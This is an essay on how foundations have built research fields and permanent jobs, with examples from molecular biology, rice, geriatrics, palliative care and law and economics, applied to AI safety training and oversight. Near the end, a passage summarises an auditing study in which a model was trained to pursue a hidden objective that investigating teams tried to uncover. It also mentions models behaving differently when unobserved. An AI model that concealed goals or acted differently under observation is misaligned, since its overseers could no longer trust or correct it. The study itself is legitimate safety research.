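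Kohler gives Weaver much of the credit, though not for the idea. He describes Weaver as a "manager of science", someone who surveyed a large area of research, looked for weak points and paid suitable people to work on them. Earlier foundation officers had avoided such decisions. The best evidence for this view is the change in biochemistry, where Weaver deliberately chose outsiders over the established leaders. Kohler later stressed that Weaver cared more about helping people who worked across disciplines than about solving particular problems.

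Some scientists disliked this approach from the start. Simon Flexner, who ran the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, warned in 1934 that the programme would tempt scientists to choose subjects for the money. He also found it odd that mathematicians and physicists should direct so much of biology. The trustee Raymond Fosdick, who was reviewing the Foundation's work, kept the programme but told Weaver to choose projects more sceptically. Two years later Weaver admitted that much of the money had only added to the quantity of research, and that the deeper changes he hoped for were still mostly potential.

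The historian Pnina Abir-Am doubts that the Rockefeller Foundation created molecular biology. García Deister (2011) sets out her case in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología*. In 1982 Abir-Am argued that Weaver's programme had moved instruments from physics into biology and let physicists "colonise" it. This sped up the study of life at the level of molecules, but molecular biology became a separate discipline only in the 1960s. By then the war had changed how governments funded science, and the relationship between physicists and biologists had changed too. She concluded that the Foundation's contribution to the new discipline was more apparent than real. Four other historians replied.

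García Deister takes the criticism further with the example of the operon, a group of genes that a bacterium switches on and off together. François Jacob and Jacques Monod described it in Paris in 1961. Researchers kept reformulating the problem of gene regulation as they worked on it, and nobody in the 1930s could have stated it in the form that Jacob and Monod solved. Yet histories often present the operon as the answer to one of the fundamental problems of life that the Foundation had chosen to support. If she is right, a funder cannot take credit for picking the right problem thirty years ahead, although it might still have picked good people.

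The Nobel Prizes won by Rockefeller grantees do not prove that the grants made a difference. Private foundations were the main source of money for biological research in American universities until 1945, and Rockefeller was among the largest, so most successful biologists of that generation would have had some Rockefeller money even if it had made no difference to them. Weaver made a similar point when he called each research grant an "experiment without a control".

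Kohler and Abir-Am partly answer different questions. The Foundation probably changed who worked on biochemistry and what instruments they had, because Weaver's grantees differed so much from the field's existing leaders. It is much less certain that molecular biology needed him to become a discipline, since chemists and biologists were already moving in that direction and governments later spent far more. The first result is enough to encourage a funder today, because bringing good researchers and equipment into a subject ten years early can be very valuable even if they would have arrived eventually.

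#### Lily Kay on the programme's social aims

In *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993), Lily Kay argues that leading scientists and their sponsors steered molecular biology towards a vision of society that they shared.

Weaver's early papers support her. In February 1934 he asked the trustees whether genetics might one day make it possible to "breed, in the future, superior men", and whether science could bring sex under rational control and make human behaviour more reasonable. A year later, the Carnegie Institution's reviewers found its eugenics records useless. The programme first went to the trustees as part of "psychobiology", a joint plan with the medical division that was supposed to produce a new science of man.

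Weaver was also trying to win over worried trustees during the Depression, one of whom wanted the Foundation to spend its money on fighting crime instead. Kohler thinks the link with psychobiology protected basic research that the trustees might otherwise have refused to fund. In 1937 Fosdick, by then president, moved hormones and sex research to the medical division. Weaver was rather relieved, and asked for more organic chemistry in their place. The social aims therefore explain much of why the Foundation funded the programme, but less of what its scientists were doing by 1940. The research had drifted away from those aims by then, and biology benefited as a result.

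### Rice biotechnology, 1984 to 2000

The Foundation used much the same method again half a century later. By the early 1980s molecular biologists were learning to map and alter plant genes, but few worked on rice, which fed a large part of the world. Nobody had made a genetic map of rice or shown that it was possible to insert new genes into it. In 1984 the trustees approved a programme they expected to last 10 to 15 years.

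According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, which keeps the Foundation's records, the staff first approached strong laboratories in the United States and Europe, including those at Cornell, Stanford, Purdue, Ghent and Leiden, and had to persuade some of them to work on rice. These laboratories had a genetic map of rice by 1988 and had inserted a new gene into the plant by 1990. The Foundation then paid for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from countries that depended on rice to train on real research projects. It placed its own staff in Asia, held international meetings and supported a journal, the *Rice Biotechnology Quarterly*, so people who had trained together stayed in touch. By the time the programme ended in 2000, more than 700 scientists from about 30 countries had taken part.

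The order of these steps matters. The Foundation spent the first years getting experienced laboratories to work on rice, which gave it supervisors who could train hundreds of others. If it had begun with 700 students, few people could have taught them the molecular biology of rice.

Rice is in some ways a better test of the method than molecular biology, because the Foundation named its subject in advance and the subject was plainly neglected. Rice later became the model plant for research on cereal genes. But this history comes from an archive with close ties to the Foundation, and it overstates the practical results. It credits golden rice, a variety with added vitamin A, with better nutrition for millions of people, though very few farmers have ever grown it. Some scientists would also have started studying rice without the Foundation's help, because working with genes rapidly became cheaper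 in the 1990s.

### MATS and the supply of mentors

The nearest equivalent in AI safety is MATS, which began in late 2021 and works like a short apprenticeship. People apply to work with particular mentors or research groups, many of them at AI companies or independent safety organisations. Mentors help choose their own fellows, often by setting a small research task and holding interviews. Fellows spend twelve weeks on a project, mostly in Berkeley or London, and meet their mentor regularly. MATS staff help with planning, writing and other work that would otherwise take up the mentor's time.

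For summer 2026, MATS advertised a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing and office space for each fellow. Like Weaver's grants, this funding pays for equipment as well as the person. Fellows whose projects go well can apply to continue for another six to twelve months, which gives them time to finish a paper and start choosing their own problems. MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors that summer, its largest group to that point.

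MATS has nearly one mentor for each fellow, which suggests that it takes supervision seriously and shows how many experienced people even a modest programme needs. In late 2025 MATS conducted 23 interviews about the kinds of people the field was short of, and found that supervisors were scarcer than juniors. The sample is small, but figures for the whole field are consistent with this finding. If each supervisor trained two fellows a year, the roughly 2,000 research fellows expected in 2026 would need 1,000 supervisors, nearly as many people as the whole field employed full-time in 2025. In practice, many fellows must be sharing a busy mentor or learning from someone with only a year or two more experience.

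### An illustrative model of supervisor growth

A simple calculation shows why this shortage is hard to fix by training more juniors. The figures in it are assumptions chosen for illustration, not measurements. Suppose each supervisor trains two fellows a year and 80% of them stay in the field, which is close to the share that MATS reports for its alumni. A quarter of those who stay become supervisors five years after their training. Each supervisor therefore produces 2 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4 new supervisors for every year of training. If 5% of existing supervisors leave each year, the number of supervisors S follows this rule:

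S(t+1) = 0.95 S(t) + 0.4 S(t−4)

The first term is the number of supervisors who remain from this year. The second is the number of fellows who trained four years ago and will be ready next year. If S multiplies by the same factor x every year, then x⁵ = 0.95x⁴ + 0.4, which gives x of about 1.17, or growth of 17% a year. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

| Assumption | Growth a year | Years to double |
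|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 17% | 4.5 |
| Fellows become supervisors after three years, not five | 22% | 3.5 |
| Twice as many fellows, half as likely to become supervisors | 17% | 4.5 |
| Twice as many fellows, just as likely to become supervisors | 26% | 3.0 |
| 10% of supervisors leave each year, not 5% | 14% | 5.4 |

Doubling the number of fellows helps a great deal if they learn just as much, but it doesn't help if each becomes half as likely to supervise others. This is plausible when mentors must divide the same few hours among more people. A fellow who gets twenty minutes a week may learn how to run experiments but not how to tell a good problem from a bad one. A programme could test this by following fellows for several years and comparing those whose mentors had one fellow with those whose mentors had four.

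Under the model, AI safety also appears to have been growing faster than its supply of supervisors can. The full-time workforce grew by roughly 40% a year between 2022 and 2025. If the number of supervisors grows by 17% or even 26% a year while the rest of the workforce grows by 40%, each supervisor has more people to supervise every year. The real rates may differ, but new supervisors would have to develop very quickly for their numbers to keep up.

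Funders can add supervisors faster by recruiting established researchers from other subjects, as Weaver did. On the original figures, a field with 100 supervisors will have about 117 a year later. Recruiting ten experienced researchers would increase that gain of 17 by more than half, and they could begin training fellows within months. For example, a statistician who has run a laboratory for fifteen years already knows how to choose projects and manage students, and mainly needs to learn the problems of AI safety. A three-year grant for such a person, with money for two students and computing, would resemble one of Weaver's project grants. Established researchers are harder to recruit than students because they have more to give up, and some would continue to pursue their old interests under a new name. Flexner's warning about people who follow the money applies here too, so a funder should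 ask for a small joint project before committing to a long grant.

A funder should also try to keep good researchers supervising students. These researchers often spend more and more of their time raising money, and companies can offer them far higher salaries. Long, flexible grants like those of the 1950s would reduce the time spent on fundraising. They would also help a little to keep supervisors from leaving for companies, since a supervisor who can promise students steady support has a reason to stay.

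### When AI can do the junior work

All of this assumes that junior researchers learn by doing the simpler parts of a project. AI systems now do much of that work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed, without any help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Anthropic reported in September that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, and "leading" is hard to define, but the definition alone is unlikely to explain such a large change within six months.

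Mentors typically give new fellows tasks that take two to four hours, such as rerunning an experiment with a different setting, cleaning a dataset, or checking whether a result holds for a second model. A mentor who can get the answer from an agent by the afternoon may see little reason to spend an hour explaining the task to a beginner. The mentor's own research would go faster, but fewer people in the field would be learning to supervise. If every supervisor in the model trained one fellow a year instead of two, the number of supervisors would grow by about 9% a year instead of 17%, and would take eight years to double.

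If OpenAI meets its goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028, money spent on training beginners now might arrive too late to matter, and funders would do better to support people who already have good judgement. A fellow who started in 2026 and took five years to become a supervisor would not be ready until 2031. But company targets often slip, and someone will still have to decide what safety research AI systems should do and whether to believe the results. An agent that finishes fifty experiments a day produces fifty results for someone to check, so the shortage of people who can do this may grow as AI does more of the routine work.

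The best response is probably to change what beginners practise. A fellow could direct several agents from the first week and spend most of the time choosing questions, designing controls and looking for mistakes. Mentors could plant errors in an agent's results and see how many the fellow catches. Programmes could also use this test to choose applicants, and it would work better than a coding exercise. If fellows practise judgement earlier, some might be ready to supervise after three years instead of five. In the model this raises growth to 22%, but nobody has yet followed fellows trained this way for long enough to know whether they are ready sooner. Fellows will still need to run some experiments by hand, because it is hard to recognise a bad measurement without having made one.

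AI also makes it easier to recruit researchers from other subjects. A few years ago, many good scientists would have needed a year of learning to program before they could join a machine-learning project. Now an AI agent can write much of the code, and a biologist or economist can contribute what they know about designing a fair test. Some of the newest programmes, such as the M3 fellowship, already look for experienced people.

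Working this way is expensive. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, a MATS fellow would spend the entire $12,000 computing budget in five days. Fellows do not need to match a company's spending on every project, and discounts from AI companies could make the budget last longer. But a fellowship meant to teach people to direct AI research will need a computing budget several times larger, even if that means taking fewer fellows.

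## Making sure there are permanent jobs

A newly trained researcher who can't find a job in the field will usually leave it, however good their training. Warren Weaver saw this in 1938, when able young physicists stayed out of biophysics because it offered few permanent jobs. A foundation can pay for jobs for a while, but then another employer has to take them over. Employers have done so most reliably when a rule or a paying customer required the work. It also helps if the employer budgets for the job every year and if a credential shows who is qualified for it. But a credential that nobody requires does little, as the John A. Hartford Foundation found during three decades of work on geriatrics.

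### Geriatrics

When Hartford turned to ageing in 1983, American medical schools had about 200 academic geriatricians, and the foundation expected the country to need 2,000 by 1990. It decided to train teachers, who would then train everyone else. From 1988 it paid for "centers of excellence" at medical schools. By 2015 these had grown in number from 10 to 28 and supported 1,164 fellows and junior faculty, at a cost of $71.5 million. These figures come from *Assessment of the Accomplishments and Impact of The John A. Hartford Foundation's Grantmaking* (2019), which the foundation commissioned from the consulting firm Isaacs/Jellinek. The assessment reports that 97% of the fellows and junior faculty kept working on ageing, and estimates that the centres alone met about half of the need projected for 1990.

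By April 2015, Hartford had granted $473.7 million in this area. Of that, 71% went to training, 18% to developing and spreading better ways of organising care, and only 5% to public policy.

The number of practising specialists did not keep pace. The United States had 6,789 certified geriatricians in 1992, 11,184 in 1996 and 8,734 in 2010. The American Geriatrics Society's *Projected Future Need for Geriatricians* gives 7,293 for 2016. The *2026 Geriatric Medicine Diplomate Report* from ABIM, the board that certifies most geriatricians, records a further fall this year. The AMA's *As population ages, need for practicing geriatricians grows more acute* reports that the population aged 65 or over rose by 60% between 2000 and 2022, while the number of certified geriatricians fell by 28%.

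The society estimates that the country will need 30,000 geriatricians by 2030, assuming that 30% of older people need one and that each can look after 700 patients. Norman Volk, a former chair of the foundation, put the need at about 20,000 in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Norman Volk, April 1, 2016* (2016). A profession has reasons to overestimate the need for its members, but there would be too few geriatricians even if the true need were half of Volk's figure.

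The peak of 1996 is misleading, though. Certification began in 1988, and for the first few years doctors could qualify for the exam through experience instead of a fellowship. The certificates expired after ten years, and many doctors let theirs lapse. Thousands of doctors who already treated old people evidently decided the credential was not worth another exam.

### Did low pay defeat the training?

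Most people who have studied the shortage of geriatricians blame pay. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, traditionally pays doctors by the visit, and a patient with six illnesses and a dozen medicines needs a long visit. Christopher Langston, Hartford's former programme director, said of the methods the foundation had taught, "If you can't squeeze it into an 11-minute visit, it's not happening." Geriatricians also train for an extra year and then often earn less than colleagues who did not.

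If pay were the whole explanation, other poorly paid specialties would have the same trouble. This can be checked in NRMP's *Medicine and Pediatric Specialties* (2025), which gives the 3 December 2025 results of the national system that matches American doctors with specialist training.

| Specialty | Places | Share filled | Applicants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 1,347 | 100% | 2,118 |
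| Endocrinology | 398 | 98% | 457 |
| Infectious disease | 447 | 61% | 278 |
| Geriatrics, through internal medicine | 318 | 41% | 138 |
| Geriatrics, through family medicine | 70 | 30% | 19 |

More training places would not have helped geriatrics, which had 388 places and 157 people who wanted one. Cardiology fits the pay explanation, because cardiologists earn far more than general doctors. Infectious disease also fits, because its pay is low, although it filled 67% of its places this December (Pfeiffer, 2026, *ID fellowship fill rates rise in 2026 Match*). Endocrinology, the treatment of diabetes and other hormone disorders, does not fit, because its training places are nearly full even though endocrinologists usually earn about as little as general internists.

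Low pay also cannot explain why the number of geriatricians rose until 1996 and then fell, since Medicare paid poorly for long visits throughout. Part of the reason may be that students rarely see the work. Axios' *New doctors just aren't that interested in geriatrics* (2023) reports that the matching programme cites both pay and little exposure to geriatrics during training. Only one in ten medical schools requires any clinical experience in the subject, down from one in four about 15 years earlier, according to Seegert's *What to know about the geriatric workforce shortage*. The foundation also blames the stigma of caring for old people.

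The most likely explanation is that a young doctor who chooses geriatrics gives up a year's income for a qualification that brings neither higher fees nor patients whom only a specialist will treat. Any internist or family doctor may treat old patients, and Medicare pays the same fee for the visit whether or not the doctor has a certificate in geriatrics. Endocrinologists have little more legal protection, but hospitals and clinics need them because general doctors habitually refer difficult diabetes and thyroid cases, while few refer a patient just for being old. This explanation is an inference from one year's figures, and some students may simply find endocrinology more interesting.

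### Hartford's success with exams

By the early 1990s, Hartford's staff and trustees had accepted that the country would never have enough geriatricians, so they began to pay for training other doctors in the care of old people. One programme, which cost $14.8 million over 27 years, worked with surgical and other specialist societies to get questions about older patients into the exams their members had to pass. The American Board of Surgery added geriatrics to its certification requirements in 2000. About 1,400 general surgeons take its certification exam each year, so by 2017 some 24,000 had needed to study the subject. Eight other specialties, including anaesthesiology and emergency medicine, had also added geriatrics to their requirements by 2014.

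Hartford had similar success in nursing. The share of bachelor's degree programmes that included geriatrics in at least one course rose from 63% in 1997 to 92% in 2003. From 2005, the American Nurses Association would consider a new or revised standard for a nursing specialty only if it addressed older patients.

Exam questions about treating older patients created a lasting need for people to teach the material, and they accounted for about 3% of Hartford's total spending. They also survived new deans and changing fashions better than the medical schools' own clinical requirements did. But they don't prove that surgeons treat older patients any better, and Isaacs/Jellinek found no agreed measure of whether care had improved.

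Hartford had much less success with Medicare's fees. Its trustees met several senators, achieved nothing and concluded that it could do little about policy. American foundations may not lobby, but they may pay for research and public education. In 2006 Hartford brought together funders for an Institute of Medicine report on the shortage, and it later supported a coalition of 29 organisations to promote the report's advice, according to the John A. Hartford Foundation's *Celebrating Thirty Years of Aging and Health* (2012). By then it had been paying for training for more than twenty years. One former staff member told Isaacs/Jellinek: "Hartford spent its money building the supply, but you need to create demand, too."

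Earlier work on fees might also have failed, because taxpayers or other doctors would have had to pay for any increase for geriatricians. But smaller changes were possible. Jürgen Unützer, who had developed a Hartford-funded method of treating depression in older patients, worked directly with Medicare officials on billing codes so that clinics could charge for it. Most of the foundation's other models of care had reached 5% or less of their possible users, often because nobody would pay for them.

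### Biomedical engineering and its customers

The Whitaker Foundation had an easier task. Uncas Whitaker left the money for it when he died in 1975, and it came to concentrate on biomedical engineering, which produces things such as pacemakers, artificial joints and scanners. By the time it closed in 2006, it had given more than $700 million, mainly to universities and medical schools, and had helped to establish about 30 programmes and departments in the field. It paid for buildings, graduate fellowships and young professors' first research grants. The universities then took on the professors' salaries.

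They could afford to because the subject attracted students, whose fees support a department every year, and because its professors could win outside research money. In 2000 Congress created a separate institute for imaging and bioengineering within the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research in the United States. Medical device makers wanted engineers too. A 1976 law required them to show that their riskiest products were safe and effective before selling them, so they needed people who could design the tests as well as the devices.

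Biomedical engineering shows that a field can keep its posts without requiring a licence. Engineers who design devices in a company do not normally need one, and most American states have no licensing exam in the subject. But demand for professors was stronger than demand for their graduates. The United States has only about 20,000 jobs titled bioengineer or biomedical engineer, while its universities award several thousand bachelor's degrees in the field every year. Device companies also hire mechanical and electrical engineers for much of the same work. Many biomedical engineering graduates do well in medicine, consulting or software instead. For a funder that wanted more people to work on devices, the number of new departments would therefore have been a poor measure of success.

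It is also hard to tell how much Whitaker contributed, because the device industry was growing anyway and students would have wanted the degree without the foundation. But universities are slow to form departments, and a donor who pays for the building and the first research grants can plausibly bring the decision forward by several years.

### Palliative care and the hospital's budget

Palliative care, which relieves the pain and distress of serious illness, is a closer comparison to geriatrics. The two fields share many patients, Medicare covers most of them, and doctors in both train for an extra year without earning much more. Yet hospitals hired palliative specialists in large numbers.

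The financier George Soros funded the Project on Death in America, which spent about $45 million between 1994 and 2003. Its best-known programme supported 87 faculty scholars, most of them doctors who already worked at medical schools. The award paid for time to do research, teach and start a palliative service in their own hospital. Because the scholars already had posts, they still had them when the funding ended. The much larger Robert Wood Johnson Foundation was funding the same cause, so the project was not solely responsible for what followed.

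One of the scholars, Diane Meier, went on to direct the Center to Advance Palliative Care, which taught hospitals how to set up a palliative care team and justify its cost. The argument was that Medicare generally pays a hospital a fixed sum for each stay, whatever the hospital spends, so the hospital saves money if a dying patient and the family talk with the team and decide against another week in intensive care. The fees for the team's visits rarely cover its salaries, but these savings can make up the difference.

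In *Cost Savings Associated With US Hospital Palliative Care Consultation Programs* (2008), Sean Morrison and colleagues estimated these savings by comparing patients in eight hospitals who had seen a palliative team with similar patients who had not. The hospitals saved about $1,700 for each patient who went home and about $4,900 for each who died there. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so the groups may have differed in unmeasured ways, such as how willing a family already was to stop treatment. Even so, a rough estimate was much more useful to a hospital's finance director than no estimate.

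About a quarter of American hospitals with fifty or more beds had a palliative care programme in 2000, and roughly 70% had one by 2019. Isaacs/Jellinek put the share among large hospitals at almost 90%. Palliative care became an officially recognised specialty in 2006, after a private board had been certifying doctors for about ten years. As in geriatrics, experienced doctors could at first take the official exam without a fellowship, but from 2013 newcomers needed one. The credentials of the two specialties had similar histories, so they cannot explain why palliative care kept growing while geriatrics shrank. The most important difference was probably that hospitals had a reason to pay for palliative care out of their own budgets.

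Employers' willingness to hire does not guarantee a lasting supply of recruits. Hospice and palliative medicine filled 79.5% of the training places that began in 2026, down from 97.2% in 2023, according to Trilliant Health's *Most Internal Medicine Residents Continue to Specialize Amid Growing Gaps in Primary and Geriatric Care*. The 2026 rate is still twice that of geriatrics.

### A rule without a qualification

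In 1988 the main body that accredits American hospitals began to require an ethics committee or something equivalent, and nearly every hospital now has one, as Muehlhauser recounts. The requirement kept bioethics in hospitals long after the founding grants had ended, but it did not specify who should do the work. A hospital could comply by asking a few doctors, a nurse and a chaplain to meet once a month. When Ellen Fox and colleagues surveyed hospitals' ethics consultants in 1999 and 2000, only about 5% had completed a fellowship or a graduate degree in bioethics.

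A law on AI could easily have the same result. If it requires a company to arrange an "independent assessment" but does not specify what the assessor must be able to do, the company can hire a firm that checks whether the paperwork is complete. Such a law would create few jobs for people who know how to find dangerous capabilities in a model.

### State institutes as employers

Government bodies are the most obvious employers for people who want to oversee AI from outside the companies that build it. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and does its own research, had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and a budget of about £66 million a year. It advertised salaries of up to about £145,000, which is high for the British civil service. The European Commission said its AI Office had more than 125 staff that year, but they included lawyers, economists and people who promote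 the use of AI, and only some worked on the safety of advanced models.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST, is much smaller. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024. If each employee costs $250,000 to $300,000 a year with overheads, the full $10 million would pay for 33 to 40 people for a year.

These figures suggest that the three bodies employ about 300 people. If one in six leaves each year, they have about 50 vacancies a year, plus any new posts their governments create. Roughly 300 fellows are training for policy and other non-research work in 2026, which is several times the number of vacancies. Geriatrics had more than twice as many training places as applicants. AI oversight may soon have the opposite problem, with several trained people for every permanent post outside the companies.

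These posts are also less permanent than they look. The British and European bodies have hired many of their specialists on fixed-term contracts, and the European contracts usually last six years at most. Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name in February 2025, and the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own body four months later. Both bodies survived, which is encouraging, but neither had a law of its own to protect it, and a minister who can change an institute's purpose so quickly could also shrink it.

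The EU AI Office has a firmer basis because the AI Act gives it duties. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate and fine the providers of general-purpose models, and it cannot do that well without staff who understand the models. A finance ministry that wants to cut those posts has to explain who will enforce the law instead.

Lower pay is the closest parallel with geriatrics. Someone who can test an advanced model can usually earn several times as much by helping to build one. Public employers offer other attractions, such as early access to unreleased models and influence over policy, and the British institute has recruited well with them. But a funder should not assume that people trained for oversight will stay in it once they have debts or children.

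### What the new state laws require

American states have begun to create demand for AI safety and oversight staff by law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that the law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

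Most of the jobs these two laws create are at the companies, which need people to write the framework, keep it up to date, and decide whether an incident is serious enough to report. The states need far fewer people to read what the companies send. New York has given this work to its Department of Financial Services, which already covers most of its costs by charging the banks and insurers it supervises. If it charges AI developers the same way, its AI jobs will not depend on the state's annual budget decisions.

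Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, goes further. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). California's legislators considered a similar requirement for SB 53 but removed it before the bill passed.

The number of jobs will depend on how thorough the audits are. If eight companies are large enough to need an annual audit, and three people spend two months on each, mostly comparing documents with the company's own promises, the audits would take 48 person-months a year, or four full-time jobs. If fifteen people spend six months on each company and run their own tests on the models, the audits would take 720 person-months, or sixty jobs. These numbers are assumptions, but they suggest that even demanding audits under one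 law would employ fewer people than the UK institute. The advantage of audit work is that it recurs every year and neither a foundation nor a government has to pay for it.

A funder who trains auditors for 2028 is also betting that the law will still be in force, and Congress could override it. In October 2026, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which would have replaced some state laws. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The safest course is to teach skills that several employers want. Someone who can design a fair test of a model's ability to help with a cyberattack could work for an auditor, a government institute, an insurer or a university.

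Europe's rules show why training should still begin before demand is certain. Under the safety chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models, companies that sign up agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. They may skip this if they have searched properly and found nobody suitable, so a shortage of evaluators can leave those models without outside evaluation.

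### Should evaluators need a licence?

The leaked Anthropic bill would not have required evaluators to hold a licence. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker overall than the main one already before Congress, but Anthropic had a reasonable case for not requiring licences.

A licence works best when a profession agrees on what its members must know. Accountants can test whether a candidate recognises an improper entry because accounting has detailed rules. Nobody has comparable rules for deciding whether a model would behave differently if it knew nobody was watching. An exam written in 2026 might test methods that are useless by 2028, and the people who wrote it would probably come from the few organisations that already do evaluations. They might unintentionally exclude the critics the field most needs. Harry Laughlin's campaign for certified "professional eugenicists" is a reminder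 that a certificate can also give false ideas official standing.

But if the law requires no qualification, the cheapest auditor has an advantage. The company chooses and pays the auditor, and it has little reason to pick the one most likely to find a problem. A requirement can last for decades without employing many people trained for it, as with ethics committees. Some control over who may do an audit is therefore necessary, even if it is too early to license individual auditors.

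An AI regulator could approve evaluation organisations and then inspect their work, as the United States does with auditors of public companies. After the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002, Congress created a board that registers audit firms, reviews a sample of their audits and can bar firms that do poor work. An AI regulator could likewise repeat a few of each evaluator's tests every year. This would require skilled staff, so it would create public jobs as well as private ones. The inspectors could also change their methods faster than a legislature could change an exam.

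A practical test would also be better than a written one. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams, who did not know what it was, to investigate. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could question the model but not examine its internal workings or training data, did not. A regulator could set a similar test for each organisation that wanted approval and replace it with a harder one every year. The test would exclude firms that only knew how to check paperwork, though passing it would not prove that a team could catch a more capable model's own deceptions, since a planted aim may be easier to find.

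Palliative medicine suggests how a credential could develop from there. For about a decade, a private board examined doctors who volunteered, which gave specialists time to work out what a competent doctor should know. The specialty then gained official recognition, but newcomers didn't need a fellowship until several years later. AI oversight could take the same steps faster. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit computer systems, began offering a certificate in AI auditing in 2025, though it mainly covers how ordinary organisations use AI. A funder could copy Hartford's work with surgeons by paying specialists to add good questions about advanced models to the exams for certificates like this one. That would reach thousands of existing auditors, including many who will never call themselves AI safety workers.

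### Choosing which posts to support

Universities offer the longest-lasting posts. A tenured professor can stay for thirty years, criticise anyone and train students throughout, which also helps with the shortage of supervisors. Departments create such posts when students want to study the subject, as they did in biomedical engineering, and computer science students now clearly want to study AI safety. But hiring is slow. A search can take a year, and AI models may change a great deal in that time. Universities also pay far less than companies and have limited access to the most capable models.

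Nonprofits can hire within weeks and pay better than most universities, but their posts usually last only as long as a grant. Even Coefficient Giving's large commitments to Redwood Research and Epoch AI cover two and three years. A nonprofit that evaluates models could become more secure if an audit law brought it regular customers, as hospitals did for palliative care. But if its fees came from the companies it examines, it could lose income by giving an honest opinion.

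AI companies offer the most money and the best access, but they do not guarantee that a safety job will last. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling superhuman AI and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It disbanded the team less than a year later. People in such jobs may do the most useful technical work in the field. But they are not oversight staff, because they need their employer's consent to publish damaging findings, except in disclosures protected by whistleblower laws.

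A sensible funder would put its largest long-term sums into university and public-sector posts, and use nonprofits to keep good people employed until those posts exist. Gifts to a university should come with conditions. For example, a foundation could pay a new professor's whole salary for three years and half of it for the next three, in return for the university's written promise to fund the post permanently afterwards. It could also ask which existing courses the professor will teach, since a department is less likely to abolish a post if it needs someone to teach those courses.

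Public employers often cannot accept private money for permanent staff, and a temporary fellow paid from outside does not add a position to the agency's budget. But a foundation can pay for the research an agency needs to request that position. Estimating the staff, salaries and equipment needed to inspect every audit under the Illinois law might cost less than a one-year fellowship. Hartford waited more than twenty years before it helped pay for a similar study in geriatrics. AI funders could fund one before the first audits begin in 2028.

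## Training people who already hold authority

New researchers and positions take years to affect public decisions. A funder can have an effect sooner by teaching the people who already make those decisions, such as judges, regulators and legislators. The best-documented attempt came from the field of law and economics. Between 1976 and 1999, almost half of American federal judges took an economics course backed by companies and conservative foundations, and they appear to have decided some kinds of cases differently afterwards.

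### How law and economics entered the law schools

Suppose a railway could spend $1,000 on a fence to remove a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $50,000 accident. The expected loss is 0.01 × $50,000, or $500, so an economist would say the railway was not careless to leave it unfenced. Lawyers had traditionally asked what a reasonable person would do, and this comparison gave them a way to calculate the answer. Economists made similar arguments about when people should be free to break contracts and how severely courts should punish crime.

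Law and economics took shape at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. Muehlhauser recounts that one of its founders, Aaron Director, came there with Volker Fund money that the economist Friedrich Hayek had arranged. The subject remained a speciality of Chicago and Yale until Henry Manne, a law professor who had also studied economics, began teaching it to other professors. His first plan, to bring economists and legal scholars together, failed but laid the foundations for what he did next, according to ProMarket's *Henry Manne's Struggle to Institutionalize Law and Economics* (2025).

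In 1971 Manne started a summer school for law professors at the University of Rochester. The two-week course taught them enough economics to use in their own research, and more than a thousand professors took it over the years. The U.S. Intellectual History Blog (2014) reports that Manne turned down an offer from Yale in 1973 and went to the University of Miami, where he could run a centre as he liked. The Law and Economics Center opened there in 1974. Gindis and Medema (2022) describe it as the model for centres that many leading law schools set up over the next two decades.

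Manne also raised money for the Olin Fellowships, which paid for economists to take law degrees. Of the 33 fellows, 16 became academics, mostly in law schools. It is hard to say how many would have done so anyway. A writer on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy doubts that the Olin fellowships offered by law schools changed anyone's career, because they mainly signalled to employers an interest in the subject. Manne's fellowships probably made more difference, since three years of law school is a large expense for someone already trained in economics.

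#### The Olin Foundation's centres

The John M. Olin Foundation spent more than $68 million on law and economics between 1977 and 2002, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Olin Brings Economic Logic Into Our Legal System*. It funded scholars, students, conferences, books and centres.

The Olin Foundation funded programmes at the most prestigious law schools first. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had programmes, other schools wanted to keep up, and between 1986 and 1989 Olin-funded programmes opened at Pennsylvania, Stanford, Berkeley, Virginia, Columbia, Duke, Georgetown and Toronto. Law schools compete for the same students and professors, so a school with no one to teach a subject that Harvard teaches is at a disadvantage. Most American law professors also took their degrees at a few elite schools, so a student who learned economics at Yale might be teaching it in Ohio ten years later,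 without any grant to the school there.

Starting law and economics programmes at these schools cost funders much less than sustaining them. Muehlhauser reports that Olin and other conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million to law and economics from 1985 to 1989, when most of the new programmes opened. Stanford alone eventually received $8.2 million, according to Stanford Law School's *Law and Economics Program Receives $3 Million Gift*. With this money it produced 296 working papers, awarded 369 research grants to staff and students, and hosted 135 visiting speakers. In 2003, after 18 years of support from Olin, Harvard Law School announced a further $10 million from the foundation, the largest foundation grant in the school's history.

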